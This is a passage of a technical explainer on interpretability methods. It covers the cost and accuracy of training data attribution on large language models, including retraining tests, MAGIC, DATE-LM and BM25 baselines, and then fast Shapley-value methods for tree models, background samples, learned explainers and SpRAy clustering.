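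By the six-operations rule, one gradient pass took about 1.7 × 10¹⁷ operations in the 110-billion-parameter test and 1.5 × 10²⁰ at *STRIDE*'s largest size. TrackStar's pass took the most, about 7.7 × 10²¹, and also covered the most tokens. It would take about 220 days on the graphics card from the retraining example, or less than a day on 256 of them.

For a 70-billion-parameter model trained on 15 trillion tokens, the same pass would take 6.3 × 10²⁴ operations, about 820 times as many. If the training data were split into passages as long as C4's, there would be 34 billion of them, and the index would take up about 3.2 petabytes (3,200 terabytes) in LoRIF's smaller format. A large company could store that, but the computation would be a harder problem. If the model saw each token only once in training, building the index would take about as many operations as training did.

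### Matching text instead

*OLMoTrace* (Liu, Blanton and colleagues, 2025) searches trillions of tokens of training data for word-for-word matches to stretches of a model's output, without using gradients. It uses a suffix array, which lists every position in the corpus in alphabetical order of the text that starts there. Each comparison halves the part of the list left to search, so finding a phrase among 4 trillion positions takes about 42 comparisons. At six bytes per position, the list would take up 24 terabytes, less than a third the size of TrackStar's index, while covering 25 times as many tokens.

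The system finds the longest matching stretches of text and ranks the documents that contain them by how well their words match. It needs the training data but not the model's weights. Because its matches are exact, it can establish that a sentence in the output also appears in a particular document, which helps in checking whether a model may have copied something.

A match doesn't show that the document caused the output. The corpus may contain the same sentence in 10,000 other places, so removing one copy would change almost nothing. The model could also have produced a common phrase without learning it from any one document.

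Influence can also come from text with different wording. For a query about a Dutch writer's native language, TrackStar's top passage gives his birthplace as Amsterdam but doesn't mention his language. Grosse and colleagues found that influence in larger models can cross languages, which exact matching can't detect.

Exact matching can also miss a direct source. *Efficient and Scalable Provenance Tracking for LLM-Generated Code Snippets* (2026) tested *OLMoTrace* on code with renamed variables. Each new name breaks a match, leaving short fragments that many programs share. *OLMoTrace* did well at ranking the true source highly for snippets of 7 tokens, but for those longer than 15 it scored about 30 to 45 percentage points below a competing method.

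Text search can still reduce the computation that gradient methods need. Using it to select 100,000 candidate passages from C4, and computing gradients only for those, would take about 3,650 times fewer gradient calculations than covering the whole corpus. But the candidates must include the passages that influenced the output. For the Disneyland query, a search for pages that mention Disneyland would miss the Gerlaw City passage, so the gradient method would never score it.

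## Whether training data attribution is accurate on large models

TrackStar ranked a passage about Gerlaw City first among 365 million for the Disneyland query. Checking whether that passage helped the model write "Walt Disney" would require retraining the model without it. Researchers have done such checks only on small models or on the short fine-tuning stage of larger ones, so the evidence on accuracy comes from much smaller settings than those where people most want to use attribution.

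### Predicting the result of retraining

The usual reference test is the linear datamodeling score (LDS). Ilyas and Engstrom (2025), in *MAGIC*, compute it in four steps:

1. Draw random subsets of the training data, all the same size.
2. Train a model on each subset and record its output for the query.
3. Predict each output from the attribution scores, usually by adding up the scores of the examples in the subset.
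4. Compute the rank correlation between the predicted and actual outputs, and average it over many queries.

Suppose an attribution method scores four passages, A to D, at 6, 3, 1 and 0 for the Disneyland query. A tester trains four models, each on two of the passages.

| Passages kept | Sum of scores | Predicted rank | Probability of "Walt Disney" | Actual rank |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A and B | 9 | 1 | 0.70 | 2 |
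| A and C | 7 | 2 | 0.80 | 1 |
| B and D | 3 | 3 | 0.30 | 3 |
| C and D | 1 | 4 | 0.10 | 4 |

With m subsets, and d for the difference between a subset's two ranks, the rank correlation is

$$\rho = 1 - \frac{6\sum d^2}{m(m^2-1)} = 1 - \frac{6 \times 2}{4 \times 15} = 0.8$$

Four subsets are far too few to test an attribution method, because a random ordering scores 0.8 or more one time in six. With 100 subsets, random scores are typically within about 0.1 of zero. *Scaling Influence Functions in LLMs through Eigenbasis-Corrected One-Bit Gradient Projection* (2026) tests methods on GPT-2 using 100 subsets, each with half the training data. It reuses public retraining results, since the same trained models can test any method.

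The number of runs doesn't have to rise with the size of the model, but each run takes longer. For the 8-billion-parameter model that Chang and colleagues trained on C4, 100 half-size runs would take about 61 years on the graphics card from the earlier examples, or 87 days on 256 of them. Training a 70-billion-parameter model with one pass through 15 trillion tokens takes about 410 times as much computation as training the C4 model, which made two passes through 160 billion tokens. 100 half-size runs of the larger model would take about two and a half years on 10,000 cards. In *DATE-LM*, Jiao, Pan and colleagues (2025) consider the test infeasible beyond fairly small language models.

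The random subsets used to compute LDS, like ContextCite's random masks, rarely leave out every copy of a repeated fact. If ten passages each teach the model the same fact, only about one in 1,000 half-size subsets leaves out all ten. A method can therefore get a high LDS without correctly predicting what would happen if every source of the fact were removed.

### The fragility dispute

An older test retrains the model with one training example removed at a time. Basu, Pope and Feizi (2020) used it on image classifiers in *Influence Functions in Deep Learning Are Fragile*. For a test image that was very hard for the classifier, they took the 40 training images with the highest influence scores, retrained without each one in turn, and computed the rank correlation between the predicted and actual changes in loss.

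| Network, from shallowest to deepest | Handwritten digits (MNIST) | Small photographs (CIFAR-10) |
|---|---|---|
| Small network, 2,600 parameters | 0.87 | not tested |
| LeNet | 0.51 | 0.69 |
| VGG13 | 0.44 | 0.63 |
| ResNet-18 | 0.26 | 0.42 |
| ResNet-50 | 0.22 | 0.36 |

Each correlation comes from only 40 training images and one test image, so small differences mean little, but the correlation clearly declines as networks get deeper. All the networks in the table used weight decay, a penalty on large parameters. Removing this penalty from a tiny flower-classification network lowered the correlation from 0.97 to 0.51. But for ResNet-18 on the photographs, the correlation was higher without the penalty (0.69), so weight decay does not always improve it.

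On ImageNet, the correlations between influence scores and retraining results were below 0.15 for both test images. When Basu and colleagues trained the original network for two more passes over all the images, the loss on one test image fell by 0.679. A single image among the 1.2 million used for training would probably have a much smaller effect, so the low correlations may be due more to unreliable retraining results than to inaccurate influence scores.

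In *If Influence Functions are the Answer, Then What is the Question?*, Bae, Ng and colleagues (2022) replied that influence functions estimate something other than the effect of retraining. They divided the mismatch into five parts:

- Retraining starts from random weights, whereas influence functions describe a small move away from the trained weights.
- The constant λ added to the Hessian keeps the estimate close to the trained weights.
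- Training usually stops before the loss reaches a minimum, so retraining can include the effect of training for longer.
- The formula treats the effect of removing an example as a straight line.
- Software solves the equation containing the Hessian only approximately.

The starting weights, λ and unfinished training caused most of the mismatch. The errors from the straight-line assumption and the approximate solution were at least ten times smaller for most networks. Influence functions closely matched the result of a different procedure, which continues training the model without the example and penalises large changes in its weights and outputs. Bae and colleagues call this the proximal Bregman response function and argue that it is good enough for tasks such as finding mislabelled examples.

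This defence of the calculation is convincing, but it doesn't help people who need to know what retraining would do, such as a publisher asking whether a model would have written "Walt Disney" without the publisher's pages. The reply also explains Basu and colleagues' results only in part. They retrained from the trained weights, so the difference in starting weights can't be the cause. Unfinished training is a more likely explanation, at least on ImageNet.

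*Theoretical and Practical Perspectives on what Influence Functions Do* (2023) finds that the predictions of influence functions become less accurate the longer training continues after a change to the training data, and concludes that they are valid only for a limited amount of fine-tuning.

The evidence on language models is also discouraging. Li, Zhao and colleagues (2024), in *Do Influence Functions Work on Large Language Models?*, found that influence functions performed poorly in most of their tests. They attribute this to errors in approximating the Hessian, uncertainty about whether fine-tuning had converged, and the definition of influence itself, since a change in a model's parameters need not change its behaviour. The last problem would remain even with a better approximation, but it applies mainly where loss is a poor guide to behaviour, because the influence formula converts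 the change in parameters into a change in loss. For example, the loss on the answer "Walt Disney" could rise slightly while the model still gives that answer.

### What randomness puts out of reach

Training the same network twice on the same data usually gives two different models, because the starting weights and the order of the examples are random. Ilyas and Engstrom split a method's average squared error into two parts:

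$$\text{error} = (\text{prediction} - \text{average output})^2 + \text{variance between runs}$$

A better attribution method can reduce only the first part. The variance between runs doesn't come from the choice of data, so no score for the data can predict it.

This puts a ceiling on the LDS. Let s² be the variance of the average output from one subset to another, n² the variance between repeated runs on the same subset, and r the number of runs per subset. Even a perfect method then has a correlation of only about

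$$\sqrt{\frac{s^2}{s^2 + n^2/r}}$$

If the two variances are equal and the tester trains once per subset, the ceiling is 0.71. Training five times per subset raises it to 0.91 but takes five times as much computation. An LDS of 0.4 is therefore hard to interpret unless the tester also reports how much repeated runs differ.

Randomness is an even bigger problem for single examples. Suppose removing one passage lowers the log-probability of "Walt Disney" by 0.01 on average, and that log-probability varies between repeated training runs with a standard deviation of 0.10. To measure the effect with a standard error of 0.005, a tester would need about 800 runs with the passage and 800 without it. Removing a group of passages is more practical because the effect is usually larger.

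### MAGIC

Ilyas and Engstrom's method, MAGIC, avoids this noise by fixing the starting weights and the order of the data, so the same data always produce the same model. The method is meant to predict how that training run would have ended without some of the examples.

For example, a model with one parameter might predict a parcel's delivery time, starting from 0 days. Each training step moves the prediction halfway towards the time one parcel took. The first parcel took 2 days and the second took 6, so the prediction goes from 0 to 1 and then to 3.5. Working backwards, the second step added 2.5, so the second parcel's influence score is 2.5. The first step added 1, but the second step halved that, so the first parcel's score is 0.5.

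| Parcels removed | Prediction from the scores | Prediction after retraining |
|---|---|---|
| first | 3.5 − 0.5 = 3.0 | 3.0 |
| second | 3.5 − 2.5 = 1.0 | 1.0 |
| both | 3.5 − 3.0 = 0.5 | 0 |

MAGIC does the same for every training example in a real run. Let f be the output, w_i the weight of example i, and s_t all the numbers that the training software holds after step t, including the model's parameters. Then

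$$\frac{\partial f}{\partial w_i} = \sum_t \frac{\partial f}{\partial s_{t+1}}\cdot\frac{\partial s_{t+1}}{\partial w_i}$$

The first factor is how much of a change made at one training step remains at the end of training, and the second is the example's direct effect on that step. Methods such as EK-FAC use only the finished model, so they can't account for how later steps changed the effect of earlier ones. MAGIC needs the training state at every step, but it stores only a few states and recomputes the rest.

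When Ilyas and Engstrom removed random 1% subsets of the data, MAGIC had an LDS of 0.96 for a small image classifier, compared with 0.25 for the best earlier method. On a fine-tuned Gemma-2B, a language model with about 2 billion parameters, MAGIC scored 0.97, while TRAK and EK-FAC did no better than chance. MAGIC also did very well on a fine-tuned GPT-2. Its predictions had the right size as well as the right order, whereas the sizes predicted by TRAK and EK-FAC were wrong by at least a factor of about ten. MAGIC's accuracy fell as more data were removed, and was noticeably lower at 20%.

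These results are excellent, but the single-run setting somewhat favours MAGIC because TRAK and EK-FAC don't use the order of the training examples. That order can greatly affect a single run.

MAGIC's main drawback is that each query takes three to five times as much computation as training the model. One image query took 15 minutes on a single graphics card. The two older methods were 20 to 100 times slower, but they can reuse most of their work for further queries, while MAGIC has to start again each time. For the 8-billion-parameter C4 model, one MAGIC query would take roughly four to six years on one card. Running the TrackStar study's 5,415 queries with MAGIC would take at least 16,000 times as much computation as training the model once.

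MAGIC also needs a training procedure in which small changes to the data have smooth effects, and many standard procedures don't meet this requirement. Ilyas and Engstrom found that starting with a few hundred ordinary training steps often fixes this, but MAGIC then can't attribute anything to the data used in those steps. They didn't test MAGIC on full language model pretraining.

### Removing or adding the top-scored data

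A test that needs less compute is to remove only the examples that a method ranks highest, retrain once and compare the result with that of removing the same number at random. Retraining doesn't cause the mismatch here that it does in ROAR, because the test is meant to measure the effect of training on different data. However, it doesn't evaluate the rest of the ranking.

The tail-patch test takes even less compute. It trains the finished model a little further on the top-scored examples and measures how much more likely the output becomes. *Data Attribution in Large Language Models via Bidirectional Gradient Optimization* (2026) uses this test for generated text and checks the results by retraining from scratch without the top 20, 50 or 100 examples, but only for four outputs. The tail-patch test is also limited because a passage that can teach the model a fact now may have contributed nothing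 to it during the original training.

Jiao and colleagues' DATE-LM benchmark tests attribution methods on practical tasks. In one task, each method selects training data for a 1-billion-parameter model, and the measure is the model's average accuracy on seven benchmarks.

| How the data were chosen | Accuracy | Relative computation |
|---|---|---|
| At random | 49.83% | 1 |
| BM25 (shared words) | 50.26% | 1 |
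| Gradient similarity | 50.26% | 11 |
| Classifier for educational text | 50.63% | 1.07 |

BM25 is a standard search formula that ranks texts by the words they share with the query, giving more weight to rare words. Here it matched gradient similarity with about a tenth of the computation. When Jiao and colleagues chose fine-tuning data for an 8-billion-parameter model, gradient similarity did slightly worse than random selection on all three target tasks. These results concern usefulness and don't show that the gradient scores were wrong, because an example can strongly influence one output without making the model better overall.

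Another DATE-LM task mixes fewer than 100 unsafe conversations into 10,000 harmless ones. On the 8-billion-parameter model, comparing internal representations scored 0.99 out of 1 at finding the unsafe conversations, while LESS, a gradient method designed for fine-tuning data, scored 0.63. When the harmless data included refusals of unsafe requests, the scores fell to 0.59 and 0.37. Both methods often misclassified the refusals as unsafe because they cover the same subjects as the unsafe conversations.

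Jiao and colleagues then removed each method's top 30 examples and retrained. On one set of harmful requests, the share that got a fully harmful answer fell from 41% to 29% with the representation method and to 23% with LESS. They take this as support for attribution, but training on none of the unsafe conversations gave 32%, and removing 30 examples shouldn't work better than removing every unsafe one. On another set of requests, removing the representation method's top 30 raised the rate from 60% to 74%. Jiao and colleagues averaged over five rounds of answers, which doesn't remove differences between training runs, so gaps of around ten points may well be noise.

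### Why searching for shared words can win

Researchers also test attribution methods by checking whether they find passages that state a given fact. Chang and colleagues found that BM25 did this better than TrackStar. But finding a passage that states a fact doesn't show that the passage influenced the model, and the same limit applies to *OLMoTrace*'s matches.

To make shared words less helpful, Jiao and colleagues planted false facts by replacing names in the training data, for example "Microsoft" with "Google". They then traced the false answers the fine-tuned models learned. The table gives the share of relevant training examples found in the top 50.

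| Method | Pythia, 1 billion | Llama 3.2, 1 billion | Llama 3.1, 8 billion |
|---|---|---|---|
| BM25 | 0.31 | 0.24 | 0.31 |
| Similar internal representations | 0.38 | 0.55 | 0.63 |
| Gradient similarity | 0.49 | 0.58 | 0.63 |
| LESS | 0.50 | 0.57 | 0.49 |
| Gradient dot product | 0.47 | 0.47 | 0.23 |

Jiao and colleagues found that attribution beats BM25 in most of their results. On the largest model, however, the best gradient method only ties with the baseline of comparing representations, and the other two gradient methods do worse. They left out EK-FAC at that size because it took too much computation. These results only partly support their conclusion that attribution consistently beats the simpler baselines.

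Yu, Wang and colleagues (2026) point out in *Elucidating the Design Space of LM Data Attribution* that earlier benchmarks differed in too many ways to show why BM25 won on some and lost on others. Their benchmark, CATT, changes one property of the training data at a time. They fine-tuned Qwen3.5-4B, a 4-billion-parameter language model, on invented facts that it couldn't have learned anywhere else, such as a function that always returns the same value.

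With one document per fact, TRAK found about 90% of the right documents. With 50 differently worded documents per fact, it found less than 10%, and EK-FAC's score fell from 70% to 45%. Adding irrelevant documents phrased like the questions reduced TRAK's score to almost zero. BM25, which ranks documents by the words they share with the query, did well throughout, mainly because each invented function has a unique name, an obvious clue that is rarely available for real facts.

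Yu and colleagues trace much of the failure to the loss function. If the model gives a training token probability p, its gradients are related by

$$\nabla L_{\text{cross-entropy}} = (1-p)\,\nabla L_{\text{log-odds}}$$

where the log-odds loss is −log(p/(1 − p)). Once the model has learned a fact well, p for the deciding word may be 0.99. Cross-entropy, the usual training loss, then multiplies that word's gradient by 0.01, and less predictable but irrelevant words dominate the document's score. Switching to log-odds and averaging only the highest-scoring tokens in each document raised recall by 35 to 72 percentage points, depending on the method.

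Yu and colleagues tested the change of loss on a separate collection of facts by removing the documents that TRAK ranked highest and retraining the model. Accuracy fell by 8% when TRAK used the usual scores and by 40% when it used log-odds. This supports the change more strongly than better recall does, because it measures what the model learned without those documents. The result also fits Chang and colleagues' suggestion that passages have small gradients once the model has learned their contents. Averaging only the top tokens made little further difference in this test, so its benefit may depend on the kind of document.

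A search that depends on wording is easy to disrupt. In *DataDignity* (2026), the best of eleven retrieval baselines had an average recall of 56% in its top ten results across nine language models. Disguising the wording of the queries lowered this to 39%. SteerFuse, one of the newer methods, did better than that baseline on the original queries, at 69%, but worse on the disguised ones, at 31%.

### Pretraining without the evidence

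Fine-tuning on invented facts is much simpler than pretraining, in which a model learns language and facts together. Sindlinger, Güven and colleagues (2026) tested attribution on pretraining in *Under the Influence*. They trained GPT-2-type models from scratch on up to 5.6 billion tokens, then trained matching models without the sentences that contained a particular grammatical pattern or fact. They ran attribution only on test items that the model trained on all the data got right and the matching model got wrong.

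For each test item, one study ranked training sentences by how much more they influenced the correct version than an incorrect one, such as "The boy hurt himself" over "The boy hurt herself". With the best method for each pattern, up to 86% of the top ten sentences contained the right pattern for phrases like "there are few cars", but only 30% did for words like "himself". BM25 scored 100% on these words because the sentences share them. For facts, the gradient methods reached at most 35%.

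Many of the other top sentences were still relevant. For example, "the boy hurt his knee" can help a model learn to write "himself". For facts in Wikipedia, 66% of the top sentences mentioned only one of the two names, such as Paris without France, and 19% mentioned both. Counting all the other top sentences as errors would probably underestimate the methods, but some may rank highly only because they are very short and mention a name, which inflates their scores.

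It is also hard to establish by retraining which sentences a model learned a fact from. The Wikipedia model correctly recalled about 660 of the 3,221 facts that its training data supported. Sindlinger and colleagues then removed the sentences that mentioned both names in a fact, along with many that mentioned only one, and trained a new model. It still recalled about 400 of those 660 facts, and it gained roughly 160 that the first model had got wrong. They attribute these gains to competition between answers, since removing mentions of "Warsaw" can make "Prague" the model's top answer for the Czech Republic. But each model was trained only once, so some of the gains could equally be due to chance, as could some of the 261 losses that the test treats as caused by the missing sentences.

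### From small models to large ones

None of these tests combines a large model with full pretraining.

| Test | Largest model | Stage of training |
|---|---|---|
| MAGIC, random removal | 2 billion parameters | fine-tuning |
| CATT, invented facts | 4 billion | fine-tuning |
| DATE-LM, top 30 removed | 8 billion | fine-tuning on about 10,000 examples |
| Sindlinger and colleagues, patterns and facts removed | about 350 million | pretraining on 5.6 billion tokens |

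By comparison, *Studying Large Language Model Generalization with Influence Functions* ran EK-FAC on a model with 52 billion parameters, and TrackStar searched nearly 29 times as many tokens as Sindlinger and colleagues used. Those runs show that attribution scores can be computed at that scale, but not that they predict the effect of retraining.

A method's accuracy on a small model is weak evidence about its accuracy on a large one. Basu and colleagues found that influence estimates were worse in deeper networks. In DATE-LM, moving from 1 to 8 billion parameters halved the recall of the gradient dot product but slightly improved that of gradient similarity.

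Planting many facts at once could make a larger test practical. A tester could invent 1,000 facts, write between 10 and 1,000 documents about each, and pretrain two models on the same ordinary text, adding the documents for half the facts to one model's training data and the rest to the other's. If only the model trained on a fact's documents can complete that fact, those documents are almost certainly the cause, and the tester can count how many of them the attribution method ranks near the top. At the scale of Chang and colleagues' C4 model, the two training runs would take about three and a half days on 256 graphics cards, compared with 87 days for an LDS test with 100 subsets.

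## Explaining a model over a whole dataset

Training data attribution slows down as the training set grows, because every training example needs a score. Feature attribution scores only the parts of one input, so for a model of a given size, an explanation takes about as long whether the training set had ten thousand examples or ten billion. The total work grows with the number of predictions to explain. A bank that has to give reasons for ten million credit decisions needs ten million explanations, and someone then has to make sense of them.

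### Exact Shapley values for trees

LIME runs the model on 5,000 masked copies of each input by default, so explaining predictions for ten million customers would require 50 billion runs. At a thousandth of a second per run, that would take about 19 months. Computing exact Shapley values is far faster for models built from decision trees.

A decision tree asks yes/no questions about a row of a table, such as "is this customer's income below 30,000?", until it reaches a leaf, which holds a number. Popular software such as XGBoost adds up the numbers from hundreds or thousands of trees. The Shapley values of a sum are the sums of the Shapley values, so a program can work on one leaf at a time, and each leaf depends only on the few features in the questions that lead to it. TreeSHAP, which Lundberg and colleagues introduced, follows each of these paths and keeps one running total for all feature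 groups of the same size, instead of trying every group. For T trees with up to L leaves each and a maximum depth of D questions, the work for one row is proportional to

$$T \cdot L \cdot D^2$$

For 100 trees with 64 leaves and a depth of 6, this is about 230,000 steps, however many columns the table has. Trying every mask for a table with 127 columns would take about 10³⁸ model runs.

Mitchell, Frank and Holmes (2020) point out in *GPUTreeShap* that running TreeSHAP can still take longer than training the model. They rewrote the algorithm for graphics cards, giving each path through a tree its own small group of processing threads. The times in the table are their times for 10,000 rows, multiplied by 1,000.

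| Model | Trees | Depth | Ten million rows, 40 processor cores | Ten million rows, one graphics card |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| House prices, medium | 100 | 8 | 21 minutes | 1.5 minutes |
| Income, large | 1,000 | 16 | 24 hours | 1.3 hours |
| Pictures of clothing, large | 10,000 | 16 | 7.2 days | 13 hours |
| Forest type, large | 8,000 | 16 | 10.8 days | 14 hours |

Each row can be explained independently, so speed increases almost in proportion to the amount of hardware. Eight graphics cards explained 1.2 million rows per second for the medium house-price model. At that rate, ten million rows would take about eight seconds.

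Scores for pairs of features are much harder to compute. On the large clothing model, Mitchell and colleagues cut the time for 200 rows from six hours to about one minute, but ten million rows would still take 37 days on one graphics card. Each row is a picture with 784 pixels and ten possible labels. At four bytes per score, storing the results for all ten million rows would take about 120 terabytes for every distinct pair of pixels and 314 gigabytes for single pixels.

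### Removing the effect of depth

Other papers speed up TreeSHAP by reducing the number of steps. *Fast TreeSHAP* (Yang, 2021) is 1.5 times faster without using more memory, and 2.5 times faster when it computes some steps in advance. This advance work grows exponentially with tree depth, so the faster version doesn't suit deep trees. *Linear TreeShap* (2022) makes the work grow in proportion to D instead of D², but rounding errors can make its results unreliable.

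Wettenstein, Mitchell and Yu (2026), in *Quadrature-TreeSHAP*, remove nearly all of the remaining dependence on depth. They start from a known way of rewriting the Shapley value. Make every other feature visible with probability p, find the average effect of adding feature i, and then average over all values of p from 0 to 1:

$$\phi_i = \int_0^1 \mathbb{E}_{S\sim p}\bigl[v(S\cup\{i\}) - v(S)\bigr]\,dp$$

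In the earlier review "not bad", adding "not" changed the output by −0.10 when "bad" was hidden and by 0.60 when it was visible. The average effect is therefore −0.10(1 − p) + 0.60p. Averaging this over p gives 0.25, the same Shapley value as before.

For a tree, the average effect is a polynomial in p, so a weighted sum of its values at a few well-chosen points gives the integral. Eight points give the exact integral when each path has at most 16 different features. In tests on trees with up to 48 different features on a path, using more than eight points made no practical difference.

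This made computing XGBoost's Shapley values 1.06 to 10.59 times faster on an ordinary processor. For a clothing model with 10,000 trees, the time for 1,000 rows fell from 51.8 to 5.6 seconds, which would cut ten million rows from six days to about 16 hours. XGBoost has adopted the processor version. The new method is also more accurate on very deep trees, because the older algorithm subtracts large, nearly equal numbers. Beyond a depth of 32, the older algorithm's scores no longer reliably added up to the change they were meant to explain. This should rarely matter, since Mitchell and colleagues say that high-performing models almost always have a depth of 16 or less.

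*QuadraSHAP* (2026) reports a further average speed-up of about five times on a graphics card, but some of those tests used batches of only 10 rows. When both methods used the same number of points, the older one was faster in the two tests on forests (groups of trees) with 64 rows per batch, so the speed-up may be smaller for a job of ten million rows.

### What each row is compared with

A decision tree needs a feature's value to choose a branch, so SHAP needs a rule for splits on hidden features. TreeSHAP's usual rule, called path-dependent, follows both branches and weights each by the share of training rows that took it. The alternative fills in the hidden feature with values from a set of real rows, called the background sample, and averages the resulting predictions.

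Suppose a tree splits customers by whether they have a low income, then splits the low-income group by whether they are under 25. It predicts a default risk of 0.30 for low-income customers under 25 and 0.10 for older ones. If 60% of low-income customers are under 25, but only 20% of all customers are, the two rules give different results for a low-income customer aged 22.

| Rule | Prediction with age hidden | Effect of revealing age |
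|---|---|---|
| Path-dependent | 0.6 × 0.30 + 0.4 × 0.10 = 0.22 | 0.08 |
| Background sample | 0.2 × 0.30 + 0.8 × 0.10 = 0.14 | 0.16 |

*From Decision Trees to Boolean Logic* (Nadel and Wettenstein, 2025) calls the background version the most accurate because it uses the share of young people among all customers. That is right if we want to know how the tree would respond to an age drawn independently of income. But the background version can also create unrealistic customers, such as a 19-year-old with 30 years of work experience, for whom the model's predictions may mean little. The path-dependent rule uses shares that depend on the order of the tree's questions, so two trees that always make the same predictions can get different explanations.

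Background samples also multiply the work, because the original algorithm compares every explained row with every background row. Nadel and Wettenstein ran tests on a network-intrusion dataset with about 3 million rows to explain and 4.9 million background rows, or about 15 trillion pairs. They estimate the original algorithm would take eight years. A 2023 method that processes the two sets separately took 44 minutes, and their own method, WOODELF, took 162 seconds on a CPU and 16 seconds on a GPU.

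WOODELF saves time by grouping similar rows. For each leaf, it records which conditions on the path to that leaf a row meets. Six conditions give only 64 possible patterns, so WOODELF counts the background rows with each pattern and computes the scores for each pattern once, then looks them up for every row it explains. The number of combinations to prepare can reach 3ᴰ per leaf, which is 729 at a depth of 6 but 43 million at a depth of 16. WOODELF is therefore best for large tables and shallow trees.

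Many users don't benefit from a large background sample. According to Nadel and Wettenstein, the standard SHAP package supports at most 100 background rows and, without warning, uses only the first 100 of any larger set. If the table is sorted by date, those rows could all come from a single day.

### How many background rows are enough

Neural networks lack the tree structure that makes large background samples practical, so using a million rows is usually infeasible. Yuan, Liu and colleagues (2022) measured the effect of using small background samples in *An empirical study of the effect of background data size*. They trained a small neural network to predict deaths among intensive-care patients and explained its predictions for 13,476 hospital admissions. For each background size, they drew 100 random samples from the training data and repeated the explanations with each.

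| Background rows | Typical variation in the score for age | Agreement on which quarter of the ranking a variable belongs to | Agreement on exact order |
|---|---|---|---|
| 100 | 0.11 | 0.87 | 0.43 |
| 500 | 0.04 | 0.90 | 0.56 |
| 1,000 | 0.03 | 0.92 | 0.64 |

The first column of results shows the published variances converted to standard deviations on the scale of the predicted probability. A variation of 0.11 is large for a probability, which ranges only from 0 to 1. The SHAP documentation suggests that 100 rows are an adequate sample, but these results don't support that advice for anyone who needs exact scores or a precise ranking.

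The rankings combine the scores of all 13,476 admissions, but they still changed from one background sample to the next. Explaining predictions for more patients wouldn't fix this, because every explanation in a run compares a patient with the same background sample. If that sample happens to contain unusually old patients, the comparison is misleading every time, and the error doesn't average out.

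Yuan and colleagues also found that the most and least important variables had the steadiest positions, and concluded that SHAP ranks them more reliably than those in the middle. Part of this pattern comes from the measure, because a variable in the top quarter can leave that quarter only by moving down, while one in a middle quarter can move out in either direction.

Computation grows in proportion to the number of background rows, so using 1,000 rows takes ten times as long as using 100. An alternative to adding rows is to choose them more carefully. *Efficient and Accurate Explanation Estimation with Distribution Compression* (Baniecki, Casalicchio and colleagues, 2024) uses kernel thinning, which picks a small set of rows whose overall distribution closely matches that of the full data. Reducing 20,000 rows to 128 took less than a second. On five datasets, using rows chosen this way reduced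 the error of SHAP and a related method by 20% to 45% compared with random samples of the same size.

They found that random sampling typically needed two to three times as many rows to reach the same accuracy. This fits the size of the improvement, because random error shrinks with the square root of the sample size, so cutting it by 39%, for example, takes about 1/0.61² = 2.7 times as many rows. Choosing the central member of each cluster of similar rows brought no consistent improvement, although Yuan and colleagues mention clustering as a way to get a representative sample.

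The comparison treats SHAP scores computed with a much larger background set as correct, so it measures sampling error, not faithfulness to the model. The saving is also modest for a task this large. For a small network with 13 input features, KernelSHAP with 128 background rows took 30 minutes to explain about 9,000 rows on a personal computer. At that rate, ten million rows would take about 23 days.

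The background sample can also change what the scores explain. About 9% of the admissions in Yuan and colleagues' data ended in death. *Balanced background and explanation data are needed in explaining deep learning models* (2022) proposes a way to balance the two outcomes in the background data. With an even mix, each score compares a patient with a group in which death is far more common than in the hospital. This may be useful for studying what distinguishes patients who die from those who survive, but the scores no longer explain why a patient's predicted risk is above the hospital's average.

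### Learning to predict the scores

Another way to save time is to train a second model that predicts attribution scores directly. FastSHAP, which Jethani and colleagues introduced, does this without needing any finished explanations to learn from. During training, it predicts a set of scores φ for an input x, hides a random group of features, and adjusts its predictions to reduce

$$\Bigl(v(S) - v(\varnothing) - \sum_{i\in S}\phi_i(x)\Bigr)^2$$

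where S is the group left visible. It draws the groups with KernelSHAP's weights, so the best possible predictions are the Shapley values. The difference is that KernelSHAP solves this problem again for every input, while FastSHAP learns one network for all of them.

PLEX learns from existing LIME or SHAP explanations. Rahulamathavan and colleagues trained it on 800 to 2,400 sentences for each of four text classifiers. PLEX's network compares the classifier's internal vector for each word with the one for the whole sentence, and learns to make their similarity match the word's LIME or SHAP score.

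Preparing the LIME scores took about an hour per classifier, and training PLEX took another six. On the smaller classifiers, PLEX then saved 5.15 seconds per short sentence compared with running 256 masked copies, so it would make up those seven hours after about 4,900 explanations. Ten million explanations would take 60 days with PLEX instead of almost two years, and running many sentences at once would shorten both times. For a long sentence, PLEX used about 3,600 times fewer operations than running 4,096 masked copies, which is roughly as expected when one run replaces thousands.

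When Rahulamathavan and colleagues removed the one to four words each method ranked highest, the classifiers' accuracy fell about as quickly with PLEX as with LIME and SHAP. For the emotions anger and surprise, it fell faster with PLEX. This may be because a network trained on thousands of noisy LIME scores learns their average pattern, which smooths out some of the sampling error.

PLEX's agreement with LIME was much lower than the headline 92% when only the most important words were compared. In the emotion task, the two methods chose the same top word nearly 80% of the time, but the overlap fell to 55% for the top two words and about 50% for the top three. A user who reads only the top three words would often see a different explanation from each method.

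Learned explainers are riskier on inputs unlike their training data. LIME reruns the classifier on altered copies of even an unusual text, and using more copies reduces the sampling error. A learned explainer has to extrapolate. One trained on tweets will also produce scores for a legal complaint, and they may be wrong without looking wrong. The same problem arises if a company updates the classifier but keeps the old explainer. PLEX's test sentences came from the same four datasets as its training sentences, so good results there don't show how it would do on a different kind of text.

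It is better to compare a random sample of the scores with a slower method, because checking that they have the right total isn't enough. Running 256 masked copies of each sentence for 10,000 of the ten million sentences would take about 16 hours. The sample should include extra inputs that differ from the training data, because an overall average could hide errors on them. It would also be practical to remove the highest-scoring word from every sentence and rerun the classifier once, which takes less than three hours for all ten million at a thousandth of a second per run.

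### Sorting thousands of heat maps

The usual summary is each feature's average absolute score over the whole dataset. This can hide a serious fault that affects few inputs. Suppose 10,000 photographs in a collection of a million show horses, and 2,000 of those have a photographer's tag in the corner. If the corner scores 0.60 when the tag is present and zero otherwise, its average score is 0.60 among the tagged pictures, 0.12 among all horse pictures and only 0.0012 over the full collection. An irrelevant region whose scores are random noise with a standard deviation of 0.01 would have an average absolute score of 0.008, so it would rank above the corner.

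Averaging signed scores creates a different problem, because opposite effects cancel. The word "not" can push one review towards positive and another towards negative, so its average score may be near zero even though the classifier relies on it constantly.

SpRAy, short for spectral relevance analysis, groups explanations instead of averaging them. Lapuschkin and colleagues introduced it in 2019 and used it on the classifier, mentioned earlier, that recognised horses by a watermark. The method has four main steps:

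1. Make a heat map for every picture of one class. Lapuschkin and colleagues used LRP.
2. Shrink the maps to the same small size.
3. Measure how similar the maps are and group them with spectral clustering, which looks for sets of maps that are closely linked to one another.
4. Have a person look at a few pictures from each group.

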